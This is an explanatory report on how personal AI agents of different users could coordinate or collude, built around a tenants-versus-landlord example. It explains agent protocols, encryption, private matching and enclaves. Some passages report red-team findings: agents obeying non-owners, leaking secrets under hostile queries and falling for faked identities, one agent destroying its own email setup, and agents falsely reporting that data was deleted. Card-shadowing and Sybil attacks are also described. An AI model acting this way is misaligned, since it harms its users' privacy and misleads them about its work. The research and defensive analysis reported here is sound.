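# Collusion and coordination between personal AI agents

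## What personal agents are and why their coordination matters

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person, with access to that person's information and some authority to deal with others. It can read its user's mail, search the web, write to people or phone them, negotiate, and pay. Economists and lawyers call the person an agent acts for its *principal*, so a personal agent's principal is its user.

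Most writing about personal agents concerns one user and one agent, such as whether the agent books the right flight and whether its user can trust it with a credit card. Other questions arise when many people have agents, because different people's agents can contact each other, discover that their users want the same thing, and act together, much as tenants do when they form a union or sellers do when they fix a price.

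### Muse and dots

Personal agents became a consumer product in the autumn of 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent with its own cloud computer and browser, which fills in forms, negotiates, remembers what its user once mentioned, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta says it can, for example, get a higher price for a used car or lower a bill. Muse asks its user before sensitive steps such as sending an email or buying something, and a separate program on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve everything that goes out to the internet. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist says her Muse found a cheaper plan at her own internet provider, then offered to phone the company's hotline and "ask for the retention team".

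OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents called "dots". The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that a dot also has its own cloud computer and can connect to over 4,000 apps. When it has no task, it does background research in a read-only mode. At first only OpenAI's more expensive plans included dots, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended them to $20-a-month subscribers and to paying users in Europe.

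Dots can make purchases, but the user must approve every transaction with a face or fingerprint scan, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases* (2026). OpenAI expects people eventually to delegate purchases within set parameters, such as a spending limit. An agent that has to ask before each payment can't commit its user to much on its own, so any agreement between such agents needs every user's approval.

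### Agents that work for the other side

When the columnist's Muse phones her internet provider, another AI agent may answer. OpenAI (2026) sells a product called Presence to firms that want agents to answer customers' questions, resolve their problems and take approved actions. A company's agent may use nearly the same technology as a dot, but its principal is the company, however friendly it is to the customer.

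A platform's agent is a less obvious case, because customers use it as if it were their own. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) call such agents "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes a bowling alley hands out. They contrast them with "bring-your-own" agents, which carry one user's instructions and memory from site to site. A platform's agent is easy to start with and has access to the platform's data and tools, so it may well do the job better, but it may also steer users towards whatever the platform earns most from.

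Amazon has its own shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, and blocks Muse. Amazon cites security and privacy, but The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* points to another reason. Outside agents threaten Amazon's advertising business, which is worth nearly $84 billion this year and depends on people browsing. Amazon is also in court with Perplexity, the maker of an AI browser. Perplexity says its users have authorised the agent to act, and Amazon says the agent breaks its access rules. A user's permission doesn't mean that a website has agreed to deal with the agent, as Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* points out.

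This difference largely determines whether users can coordinate through their agents. Shoppers who wanted to bargain with Amazon as a group could hardly do it through Alexa. But "bring-your-own" agents are not always fully independent either. Muse comes from Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising. Meta says it keeps users' conversations with Muse out of its ad systems, but it is still the single supplier of millions of agents that nominally act for different people.

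### Coordination and collusion

*Coordination* here means that agents of different principals make their actions depend on each other's, by agreement or shared expectation. The term does not imply wrongdoing. For example, ten agents coordinate when they choose a restaurant for ten friends. *Collusion* is coordination that serves the participants at the expense of outsiders or in violation of rules that bind the participants.

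Suppose a few tenants in a building with a broken lift talk and find out that the landlord has ignored everybody's letters. They agree on a demand, promise each other that nobody will sign a new lease separately, and send one tenant to bargain. Afterwards they check whether anyone has broken the agreement. Now suppose five paving contractors who bid for a town's road work talk at a trade fair and find out that they all think prices are too low. They agree on a minimum bid, promise not to undercut it, and check the results of each tender for anyone who did.

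The steps are the same in both stories, and someone who read only the messages, with the nouns blacked out, would have trouble telling the stories apart. But the effects differ. The tenants get a working lift, while the contractors earn more because the town's taxpayers pay more for the same road. Competition law generally forbids agreements like the contractors'.

That contrast is a little too simple, because the landlord is also outside the group. If the tenants had demanded a rent cut instead of a repair, the landlord would have lost every dollar they gained. Read literally, the definition of collusion would then cover the tenants' union too. To tell the cases apart, the definition needs some account of where the gains come from. Economists call the total gain from a deal the *surplus*, which the parties divide by bargaining. If a tenant would pay up to $1,600 a month for an apartment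 and the landlord would accept anything above $1,200, the surplus is $400 a month. At a rent of $1,500, the landlord gets $300 of it and the tenant gets $100.

Coordination can transfer surplus from one side to the other, create it, or destroy it. Suppose the repair costs the landlord $20,000 and is worth $50,000 to the tenants together. The repair would create a surplus of $30,000, but nobody gets it while each tenant complains alone. If a union pays the landlord $30,000 for the repair, the landlord gains $10,000 and the tenants gain $20,000. The price-fixing ring transfers surplus from the town to the contractors and probably destroys some, since the town will pave fewer roads at the higher price. A union that only pushes down the rent falls between these two cases, and people's opinion of it tends to depend on their opinion of landlords.

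### Why cheap bargaining matters

The lift was worth repairing all along, but nobody arranged it. Economists usually explain such failures by *transaction costs*, the time, money and effort needed to find the people concerned, agree on terms, and make sure that everyone keeps to them. This explanation goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining took little money or effort, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal, without a regulator.

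For example, a factory might earn an extra $500,000 a year from a night shift whose soot does $800,000 of damage to the hotel next door. If the factory has the right to emit soot, the hotel can pay it $650,000 to close the shift, leaving each side $150,000 better off. If the hotel has the right to clean air, the factory closes the shift because it would have to pay the hotel at least $800,000 to keep it running, more than the shift earns. If the damage were only $300,000, the shift would run in both cases, but the factory would have to pay the hotel if the hotel held the right. Who holds the right therefore affects who pays, but bargaining leads to the same decision about the shift.

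If the soot did $80 of damage to each of 10,000 households instead of harming one hotel, the total would still be $800,000, and a deal to close the night shift would still create a surplus of $300,000, or $30 per household. But somebody would have to find the households, ask each what clean air is worth to it, collect the money, and check that the factory stays closed at night. If all this cost more than $30 per household, which is perhaps the value of an hour of one person's time, the deal would not happen.

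Shahidi and colleagues claim that AI agents can greatly reduce these transaction costs, because an agent could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. A person with a job will give up after bargaining with two or three landlords, while an agent can bargain with fifty at once for months. The chapter imagines agents that start in January 2026 on rentals for the summer of 2027. Agents also lead people to attempt things that previously weren't worth the effort.

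The chapter is economic reasoning about systems that barely existed when it came out, and it leaves the net effect on welfare open. It points out that using an agent can make sense for each person and still make the market worse. For example, when agents write a tailored application for every job, employers receive many applications that they can't sort. Firms may also respond to agents that make people better shoppers by making their prices harder to compare.

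The chapter mostly follows single agents, each acting for its own principal. Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* extends the argument to groups. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has a "personal advocate", an agent closely tied to its principal, which can state that person's preferences to millions of other agents in far more detail than any vote or petition allows. In his example, a factory proposes to increase its emissions. The agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and present a non-negotiable collective price for accepting the pollution. Krier calls the result a "digital union", a counterweight to concentrated wealth for people who are now too numerous and scattered to organise.

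The picture is attractive, but describing the negotiation as taking a nanosecond leaves out most of the difficulty. Suppose the extra emissions would earn the factory $2 million and do the residents $800,000 of harm. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off. A union that demands $1.9 million gets nearly the whole surplus of $1.2 million. If it insists on $2.1 million, there is no deal and neither side gains anything. The residents' agents don't know how much the factory would earn. They also have to agree on how to share the money between a family with an asthmatic child and a man who is hardly ever home, and any resident whose consent the deal requires can hold out for more. Krier recognizes the holdout problem and proposes a bargaining club that turns the residents' private minimum prices into a single offer.

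Krier also concedes that easy bargaining does not settle who should hold the right at the start, and that the answer affects more than who pays. A poor farmer who needs cash now may sell the right to clean air for very little. People also tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. So the result in the hotel example, where the soot stops whoever holds the right, may not hold for real people, however good their agents are.

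Lower transaction costs help everyone who wants to organise, including sellers, a problem to which the essay gives less attention. Five contractors can fix a price over dinner, but two hundred would struggle to because of the work of finding, persuading and policing so many firms. That difficulty has probably protected many customers. Agents that do this work for residents at almost no cost could do it for the firms as well.

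### One hundred tenants and a landlord

The rest of this report uses the example of a building with 100 apartments and one landlord. Each tenant pays $1,500 a month, all the leases end in the same month, and the landlord has announced a new rent of $1,650. The increase would cost each tenant $1,800 a year, or $180,000 across the building.

Every tenant has a personal agent with access to their lease, mail and bank account. One tenant has a job offer in another city and will probably leave anyway. Another has children at the school across the street and would pay $1,800 a month rather than move. A few are behind with the rent and don't want the neighbours to know. The landlord sees all 100 leases, but each tenant sees only their own.

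Without agents, a tenant who wanted to organise the building would have to knock on 99 doors. At half an hour per door, that is about 50 hours of work for a benefit that tenants who didn't help would also receive. Agents might have the same conversations in a few minutes.

The example is still hypothetical in late 2026. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse was downloaded about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express, or roughly once for every fifty American households. In its announcement, Meta doesn't describe any way for one user's Muse to work with another's, and it stresses that no one else's agent can reach the computer on which a Muse runs.

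For the tenants to act as one, their agents would have to do five things:

1. They have to reach each other, which means finding the other 99 agents, checking that each really acts for a tenant of the building, and talking where the landlord can't listen.
2. They have to find a common interest, ideally without telling the whole building who is behind with the rent.
3. They have to commit, so that enough tenants stand behind one demand and each can count on the others not to sign separately.
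4. They have to bargain with the landlord, who may have an agent too, and decide which offer is good enough.
5. They have to stay loyal, each to its own tenant, even where the group, the landlord or the company that supplies the agent would gain if it did otherwise.

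## How agents of different people identify each other and talk privately

Suppose the tenant of apartment 12 asks her agent whether any neighbours would fight the rent increase. The agent writes to the agent of apartment 40 and gets an answer a few seconds later. The first agent has to find the second, check whom it acts for, open a connection that outsiders can't read, exchange messages, and then keep or delete the record. Existing standards cover some of these steps well and others hardly at all.

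### The two main protocols

A protocol is a set of message rules that lets programs from different makers work together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools, data and services (Jones, 2026, *MCP Is Growing Up*). Apartment 12's agent could use MCP to look up the lease in its user's files. As of July 2026, MCP's main developer kits had almost half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

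Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, specifies how agents communicate. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes it in terms of four objects. An Agent Card is a file with an agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. A task is a unit of work with an ID and a status, such as "working" or "completed". Messages carry text, files or data, and artifacts are the results. Neither agent sees the other's model, memory, tools or plans, so apartment 40's agent can answer a question about the rent without giving a neighbour access to its user's mailbox. More than 150 organisations support A2A.

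### Finding the neighbour's agent

An A2A agent publishes its card at a fixed path on its web domain, where anyone who knows the domain can fetch it. This suits companies, but few tenants have a domain, and a domain wouldn't show which building a tenant lives in. Ghumare points out that A2A has no standard registry, so somebody would have to compile a list for the building. A notice in the lobby with a link might be enough, but the landlord could read it too and use a public list of agents that want to organise to identify tenants to watch.

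### Proving who an agent works for

Apartment 12's agent now has a card that supposedly belongs to apartment 40, but anyone could have written it. In an attack called shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so the messages go to the attacker. A landlord could collect the tenants' plans this way.

A2A's defence is a digital signature. The publisher puts the card into a standard form and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the card has changed. Ghumare stresses that a valid signature proves the card is intact but doesn't show whether the key's holder is trustworthy.

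Apartment 12's agent therefore also needs to establish whose agent the key belongs to, whether that person rents apartment 40, and whether they have authorised their agent to discuss the rent or promise anything. When A2A moved to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, Google named agent identity and delegated authority among the standards it was still working towards.

The tenancy is probably the easiest of these to prove. Someone could drop a slip with a different code into each of the 100 letterboxes. An agent that returns the code from letterbox 40 acts for somebody who can open that letterbox. The check would cost almost nothing, though it would fail for empty apartments, where the landlord has the key. A copy of the lease would be stronger evidence, but it would show the neighbour everything else in it.

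An agent's authority is harder to verify because it has limits. A tenant may be happy for her agent to share information with the neighbours but not to promise that she'll refuse a new lease. A2A lets an agent pause a task when it needs a credential or a person's approval. The pause doesn't grant permission, and one approval doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task. This fits agents like Muse and dots, which already ask their users before sensitive steps. But the protocol only carries the request, so the neighbour's agent still has to decide what counts as good evidence of a user's approval.

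Agents can also fail at this when somebody lies to them. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a February 2026 test in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of a computer. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and were vulnerable to faked identities. The researchers were looking for failures and didn't estimate how often they occur. They also ignored the software's advice against letting several people use one agent. But a bloc of tenants needs agents that talk to strangers, which is the situation the advice warns about.

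### Encrypting a conversation between two agents or a hundred

A2A requires HTTPS for real-world use, according to the A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*. HTTPS, which also protects ordinary websites, encrypts the connection between two machines. If apartment 12's agent connects directly to apartment 40's, nobody along the route can read the messages. If the messages go through a chat service, HTTPS protects them on the way to and from the service, but the service itself can read them. End-to-end encryption prevents this, because only the two agents have the key.

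It may seem impossible for two agents to agree on a secret key when a server relays every message between them. The classic solution is the Diffie–Hellman exchange, shown here with tiny numbers:

1. The agents openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5.
2. Apartment 12's agent picks a secret number, 6. It computes 5⁶, divides by 23, and sends the remainder, 8.
3. Apartment 40's agent picks 15 and does the same with 5¹⁵, which gives 19.
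4. The first agent raises 19 to the power of 6, the second raises 8 to the power of 15, and both take the remainder after dividing by 23. Both get 2, because both have computed the remainder of 5 to the power of 6 × 15.

The server has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but neither of the secret numbers. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out the key from what the server saw. But the server could run a separate exchange with each agent while posing as the other. To prevent this, the agents sign the numbers they send. Each checks the other's signature with a public key it already trusts, so the agents need a way to identify each other before they can talk privately.

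If 100 agents shared keys only in pairs, an agent writing to all the others would have to encrypt each message 99 times. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol*, an internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, specifies how groups of two to thousands can share a single key, even if the members are never online together. MLS arranges the members as the leaves of a tree. Each member knows the secrets between its own leaf and the root, and MLS derives the group's key from the secret at the root. To renew its keys, a member replaces only the secrets on its own path, about seven in a group of 100. The group also changes its key when it removes a member, so the removed member can't read later messages.

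MLS also limits the damage if someone steals an agent's keys. The thief can't decrypt earlier messages if the agent has deleted its old keys, and loses access to new messages once the agent renews its keys. Neither protection helps if the agent has kept a readable copy of the conversation.

### What encryption leaves visible

In ordinary messaging, the "ends" in end-to-end encryption are usually people's phones, but an agent's end is wherever the agent runs. A language model can't normally work with encrypted text, so the agent has to decrypt each message first. Muse and dots run on cloud computers, so the decrypted message ends up on a machine that Meta or OpenAI controls, and the provider could technically read it. Whether anyone does depends on the provider's policies and the law. Trusted execution environments, explained in the next section, could keep the data from the machine's owner.

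The problem is worse in a group. If 99 tenants ran agents entirely on their own hardware and one used a hosted agent, that agent's provider would still have access to every message to the group. Any member can also pass the messages on to the landlord.

Encryption also leaves *metadata* visible: who writes to whom, when, and how much. A chat service that can't read the messages might still see 60 agents from one address join a group two days after the landlord announced a rent increase. Some protocols expose metadata on purpose. In the July 2026 version of MCP, every request names the tool it calls in a header, so that the machines that route traffic don't have to open the body, according to Model Context Protocol. A tenant who is behind with the rent needs the content of the messages protected, but the group may have a greater need to hide that it exists.

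A user who distrusts the providers can run an agent at home. OpenClaw, the open-source framework in the study by Shapira and colleagues, runs on the user's own device and connects a model of the user's choice to messaging, memory and tools. But if the user chooses a commercial cloud model, the text still goes to that model's provider. To keep the text from every provider, the user has to run the model at home too, which requires sufficiently powerful hardware and a model with public weights.

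Running everything at home is also risky because OpenClaw, by default, has access to all the files, passwords and services on a personal computer. The researchers put their agents on rented cloud machines partly so that the owner could choose what each agent may reach. Anyone who tricks a carelessly installed home agent could gain access to the user's whole computer, whereas a hosted agent exposes its user's messages to one large company. Most tenants would probably choose the hosted agent because it is less work, so a tenants' group should assume that at least one provider could read its messages.

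### Keeping or deleting the record

In A2A, an agent may want to return to a task hours later, so Ghumare recommends keeping task records in a database. Version 1.0 requires an authorisation check on every operation, and an agent that requests a list of tasks gets only those it is allowed to see, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). The landlord's agent therefore couldn't get the tenants' tasks just by asking. But both tenants' agents may hold copies of the conversation, and their providers may have more.

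Apartment 12's agent can delete its own copy and ask apartment 40's agent to do the same, but it can't check that the other copy is gone. Even an honest agent may be wrong about what it has deleted. Shapira and colleagues had an outsider give an agent called Ash a fictional password to keep secret, then press it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its whole email setup. It lost access to its own mail and had no reliable way to check that the secret was gone. In other cases in the study, agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

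Tenants also have a reason to keep records. If the tenant in apartment 40 promises not to sign separately and then does, the neighbours will want proof of the promise. The landlord could use the same record if it leaked.

### When no single party is in charge

A hundred tenants' agents need more than pairwise conversations to reach a joint decision. Qian, Fang and Li (2026) argue in *MPAC* that MCP and A2A both assume a single principal who owns and trusts every agent involved. This seems too strong for A2A, since Ghumare's main example is an agent that passes a job to another company's agent it has had no earlier contact with. But A2A is still built around one agent giving another a job, and no tenant's agent has authority over a neighbour's.

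Qian and colleagues say that when the principals are independent, nobody can settle a dispute on their own authority, the agents can't take each other's honesty for granted, and each principal needs a way to check afterwards who did what. In MPAC, their proposed protocol, agents announce what they intend to do before they do it. A program called the coordinator compares the announcements and reports conflicts, the agents respond, and an arbiter settles what they can't resolve. People can step in and overrule the agents. If apartment 12's agent announced that it would sign a new lease on Friday, while the group planned to hold out until the end of the month, the coordinator could report the conflict before anyone signed.

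In one demonstration, three agents planned a five-day trip for a father, a mother and a child. The father's agent proposed camping on days two and three, and the mother's proposed a boutique guesthouse on day two. They agreed on the guesthouse for day two and camping for day three. In another test, three agents reviewed connected pieces of software in 27 seconds with MPAC, compared with 132 seconds without it. This was a single run, and without MPAC the agents worked one after another, with people mediating between them. Much of the time saved must have come from working in parallel, which agents in an ordinary group chat could also do.

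The bigger problem for the tenants is that MPAC assumes an honest coordinator and leaves issuing identities and managing keys to others. The coordinator receives every announcement and decides the order in which actions count, so the tenants would have to trust whoever runs it. Qian and colleagues call the protocol a draft and don't ask anyone to use it in production yet.

### One person with many agents

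A bloc's strength depends largely on how many people are in it, and that number is easy to fake when another agent costs almost nothing. Suppose the tenants agree to send their demand once 60 have joined. If the landlord secretly registers 25 invented tenants, the demand goes out with only 35 real people behind it. The invented tenants then drop out, and the landlord knows who the other 35 are. They could also stay and vote for a weaker demand. A real tenant could cheat too, by running ten agents to get ten votes. The possibility of faking would hurt even an honest bloc, because the landlord would have no reason to believe its claim that 80 tenants have joined.

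In a *Sybil attack*, one person controls many identities that appear to be independent. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that went viral in early 2026, showed how easy this can be. The security firm Wiz got into its database and found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents per owner (Wiz, *Hacking Moltbook*). Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and people could post as "agents" themselves. Wiz's head of threat exposure told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post.

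Wiz concluded that Moltbook "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio of agents to owners doesn't prove this on its own, because a few owners with enormous fleets could account for most of the agents, and someone with several agents isn't necessarily pretending to be several people. The stronger finding is that Moltbook had no way to tell whether people were doing this. The exposed database contained login keys that would have let an outsider take over any agent's account, and 4,060 unencrypted private conversations between agents. Moltbook fixed the security flaws within hours of Wiz's warning.

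*Proof of personhood* is meant to stop such fakes. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who hasn't registered before, then gives them a digital credential. The check can use, for example, an identity document, an iris scan or a meeting in person. The credential doesn't have to reveal a name. In some designs, the user's device combines a secret number with the name of a group to produce a pseudonym. A person always gets the same pseudonym in a given group, so she can't join twice, but she gets a different one in each other group, so two groups can't match their member lists.

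These credentials have drawbacks. Some people have no documents or don't want anyone to scan their eyes. The issuer gains power over who can take part, and any records it keeps could leak. People can also lend or sell their credentials. In the example, the landlord could buy credentials for the invented tenants from 25 strangers at $20 each, or $500 in total, while the rent increase is worth $180,000 a year. A credential also doesn't show whether the agent does what the person wants.

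In the building, one code per letterbox would work better than proof of personhood, because the tenants need to know that each member represents one lease. Proof of personhood could let the landlord in and give a family of four in one apartment four votes. It makes more sense for a group that doesn't share a building, such as people across the country who want to buy the same heat pump at a discount.

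## How agents find shared interests without exposing their users

Once apartment 12's agent knows that it has reached a real neighbour's agent, it could ask whether the neighbour would fight the rent increase. But asking reveals that its own user probably would. If the neighbour is friendly with the landlord, the agent has just identified the tenant in apartment 12 as the building's organiser, shortly before the landlord decides whether to renew her lease.

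The risk falls mostly on whoever speaks first, because a landlord can easily refuse to renew one lease but can't easily replace 40 tenants at once. If everyone waits for somebody else to speak, all 100 tenants may object to the rent increase while each believes they're alone. Huberman, Franklin and Hogg (1999) described a similar obstacle in early online commerce, where people were reluctant to reveal their preferences even to find others who shared them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency* lists private information among the main causes of failed cooperation and invites proposals for agents that reveal it only under set conditions.

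Agents have an advantage over people here because a program can compare two secrets and then erase them. *Private matching* is a procedure that lets parties learn what they have in common and little or nothing else.

### Matchmaking in the background

In 2026 the research organisation Forethought sketched a service it called "background networking". A user gives a helper program access to their social media posts, search profile and chatbot history. A language model condenses these into a private profile of what the user wants and can offer, and may interview the user about the most uncertain points. The profiles go into a searchable "wish registry". Each user's helper searches the registry, gets only enough information about a possible match to judge whether it is worth pursuing, and tells the user about promising ones.

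Nobody in the building would have to decide to organise. The tenant in apartment 12 might get a message saying that 30 of her neighbours are unhappy about the rent. Forethought thinks current systems could support small versions of this.

Forethought also acknowledges a conflict it doesn't know how to resolve. If the profiles are easy to see, companies and governments can use them for surveillance, and others can use them for harassment. If the profiles are completely private, criminals can find partners as safely as tenants can. Forethought suggests that some kind of filter might control who sees which data, but it doesn't specify the rule. The filter would have to distinguish the tenants from the paving contractors who fix their bids, even though the two groups' messages look nearly the same. It would also have to read the messages, which would weaken the privacy the tenants need.

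### Comparing two lists without showing them

Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on the narrower problem of comparing secrets. *A More Efficient Cryptographic Matchmaking Protocol* (Meadows, 1986) describes how two people who distrust each other can check whether they hold matching credentials and reveal them only if they do. *Matching Secrets in the Absence of a Continuously Available Trusted Authority* (Meadows and Mutchler, 1987) presents such a protocol based on the same hard mathematical problem that secures the Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

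The version for whole lists is *private set intersection*. Two agents each hold a list of topics and want to learn which topics are on both. They start with a hash function, which turns any text into a number and always turns the same text into the same number. Exchanging the hashes alone wouldn't protect anyone, because an agent could hash "rent", "noise" and every other likely topic itself and look for the results on its neighbour's list. So each agent also disguises its hashes with a secret exponent:

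1. The agents agree on a hash function and on the number 23. The topics rent, noise and parking hash to 4, 9 and 13.
2. Agent A's user cares about rent and noise. A picks the secret exponent 3, computes 4³ and 9³, divides each by 23, and sends the remainders, 18 and 16.
3. Agent B's user cares about rent and parking. B picks the secret exponent 5, does the same with 4⁵ and 13⁵, and sends 12 and 4.
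4. Each agent raises the numbers it has received to its own secret exponent and again takes the remainders. B turns 18 and 16 into 3 and 6, and A turns 12 and 4 into 3 and 18.
5. The agents exchange these results in the original order. A's list is now 3 and 6, and B's is 3 and 18. Only 3 is on both lists, and both agents know that it came from their entry for rent.

The method works because the order of the exponents doesn't matter. Both agents get 4 to the power of 15 for rent, although neither knows the other's exponent. A also sees an 18 that stands for B's other topic, but it can't tell that the topic is parking.

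With numbers this small, however, A can find out. It knows that B turned the hash of rent, 4, into 12, so it tries 4², 4³ and so on until 4⁵ gives 12. Then it raises the hashes of the other topics to the fifth power, finds that parking gives 4, and has B's whole list. Real systems make this search impractical by using numbers as long as those in the previous section's key exchange, or an equivalent calculation on elliptic curves. According to *DP-PSI* (2022), the method's security depends on the "Decisional Diffie-Hellman" assumption, which is roughly that someone who sees the numbers disguised with one exponent can't distinguish the numbers disguised with both from random ones.

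Sometimes only one side should learn the result. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) describes a one-sided version in which one party returns the other's doubly disguised numbers but doesn't get its own back. The mutual version needs an extra message. It also needs an encrypted connection, because someone who intercepts the exchange could count the matches. It can be unfair too, since whichever agent gets the other's results first can end the exchange and keep the answer to itself.

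### False entries and repeated queries

The protocol hides the topics that don't match but reveals the ones that do. *DP-PSI* stresses that the basic method does not protect this intersection. If two tenants both enter "behind with the rent", each learns that the other entered it. They may both welcome this, or one may have lied to find out about the other.

The calculation does not check whether agent A's user really cares about noise. A landlord's agent posing as a tenant's could enter "rent", "tenants' union" and "legal action" and learn which of them the other agent has listed. In the worked example, an agent that entered all three topics would learn B's complete list, however large the numbers were.

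The group could limit each comparison to two topics from a menu of 30, but an agent allowed to repeat the comparison could cover the whole menu in 15 rounds. If B refused a second comparison with the same neighbour, the landlord would need to invent 15 neighbours, each comparing two topics. The privacy of the lists therefore depends on the identity checks described in the previous section. Those checks can confirm that someone lives in apartment 12, but they can hardly confirm that the noise bothers him.

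Reusing a secret exponent creates another leak. *Assessing Disease Exposure Risk with Location Data* (2020) proposed private set intersection for phone apps that check whether a user has been near infected people. Its server can reuse the same exponent and disguised list for many users, which saves computation. If a tenant's agent did this, two neighbours could compare their copies of the list and notice that it had grown by one entry the day after the landlord's letter. The list wouldn't reveal the new topic, but the timing would let them make a good guess.

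A more cautious agent could start by asking only how many topics match. *EsPRESSo* (2011) describes a protocol in which the second party shuffles the doubly disguised numbers before returning them, so the first party can count the matches but can't tell which of its topics they belong to. Two tenants could learn that they share one concern and then decide whether to reveal it. But a dishonest agent could still test for a specific topic by entering only "tenants' union", because a count of one would mean that the other agent had entered it too.

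### Interests that people put in words

All these protocols match only identical entries. "Rent increase" and "rent rise" have unrelated hashes, so they don't match. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* reduces the problem with a different kind of hash, which tends to give similar records the same value. This helps with a misspelt name, but not when one tenant writes that "the new rent is outrageous" and another writes that "we may have to take Mia out of her school". The two sentences share no words, though both tenants would probably oppose the increase.

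One solution is for each agent to translate its user's words into topics from a fixed list, then compare topics with the other agents using ordinary private set intersection. The user's words never leave the agent. This takes little computation and is probably good enough for a single question such as the rent. But the topic "rent" doesn't distinguish a tenant who rejects any increase from one who would accept $1,600 and a repaired lift. Somebody also has to write the list in advance, so the agents can't find a match on a problem nobody foresaw, such as mould behind a shared wall.

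A language model could compare the original texts instead, but then whoever runs the model could read them. Cryptography can in theory run a model on data that stays encrypted, although this is extremely slow in practice. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite a system that takes about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) with a fairly small model, so a two-sentence answer would take hours.

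### How a trusted execution environment works

A faster method uses special hardware. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is an isolated part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so the machine's owner can't read or change what runs inside. Major cloud providers already offer enclaves. Duddu and He cite tests in which running a model inside one added less than 7% overhead.

The tenants' agents also need to know that they're sending their users' grievances to a real enclave that runs the right program. The hardware proves this by *remote attestation*:

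1. The agents know the program's hash in advance, because somebody they trust has read the code and published it.
2. Apartment 12's agent sends the machine a fresh random number.
3. The processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs this hash together with the random number. The signing key is inside the hardware, where the owner can't get at it.
4. The agent checks the signature with a public key that it trusts because of the manufacturer. It also checks that the hash is the expected one and that the random number is its own, since otherwise the machine might be replaying an old answer.
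5. Only then does the agent send its user's text, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.

Attestation proves which program is running, but doesn't show that the program is trustworthy. A program that sends every grievance to the landlord would pass the check if the agents expected its hash. The tenants also have to trust the manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and hope that nobody has found a way around the isolation. Attackers can sometimes infer what an enclave is doing through side-channel attacks, which use clues such as how long it takes or how much power it uses.

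The same hardware could help with the hosted agents from the previous section, whose providers can technically read their users' messages. If every part of the agent that handles the text, including the model, ran inside an enclave, the provider couldn't read the messages even though it held the machine.

### A model as the trusted intermediary

People who need to compare secrets have traditionally hired somebody discreet, such as a lawyer or a broker. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model could take this role. The parties agree in advance on the model, its prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model must keep no memory of what it has read. In one of the paper's examples, research groups submit lists of their unpublished projects and receive only a single yes or no on whether they are competing.

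Apartments 12 and 40 could use the same arrangement. Each agent would submit a paragraph about what its user wants, and the model would be prompted to check whether both tenants would support a common demand. In another example from the same paper, a model watches camera recordings of rented business premises and alerts the landlord and the renter only if there is serious damage.

Restricting the output to yes or no strongly limits what a single answer can reveal, but twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. A curious neighbour could ask twenty questions by changing his own paragraph each time. A model without memory has no record of his earlier questions, so something outside the model has to count them, and that record shows who has been looking for allies.

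Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. A mathematician can prove that a protocol computes an intersection correctly, but not that it correctly judges whether two tenants would support the same demand, because that question has no exact definition. They also note that cryptographic methods may be the better choice when the input is small and structured.

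Duddu and He built a working version with three small open models. In the test closest to the tenants' problem, each party held a private set of short Wikipedia texts, and the model had to name the subject categories that all the sets shared. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, penalising both missed and invented categories. Without extra protection, the models scored between 0.68 and 0.78. With it, they scored between 0.64 and 0.69, so they made many mistakes on a task much simpler than working out what tenants want. Larger models would probably do better.

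The extra protection was necessary because an enclave doesn't stop a model from revealing a secret in its answer. Under hostile queries, the unprotected models disclosed another party's sensitive data in 49% to 100% of answers. Duddu and He trained the models to resist such queries and added a second model that checks every answer and rewrites suspicious ones. This reduced the rate to 2% to 4%. They also padded the answers to a fixed length so the response time wouldn't reveal how many categories matched.

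The protected models still leaked sensitive information in response to 2% to 4% of ordinary queries. If those rates held, a tenants' group that ran one comparison a week could expect one or two leaks a year. Duddu and He acknowledge that the real rate may be higher, because the test counted only sensitive items flagged by an automatic tool. The tool looked for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, so it would miss a phrase such as "behind with the rent". The speed experiments covered groups of two to six parties, and the study did not cover side-channel attacks on the hardware.

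### Deleting the conversation if nothing comes of it

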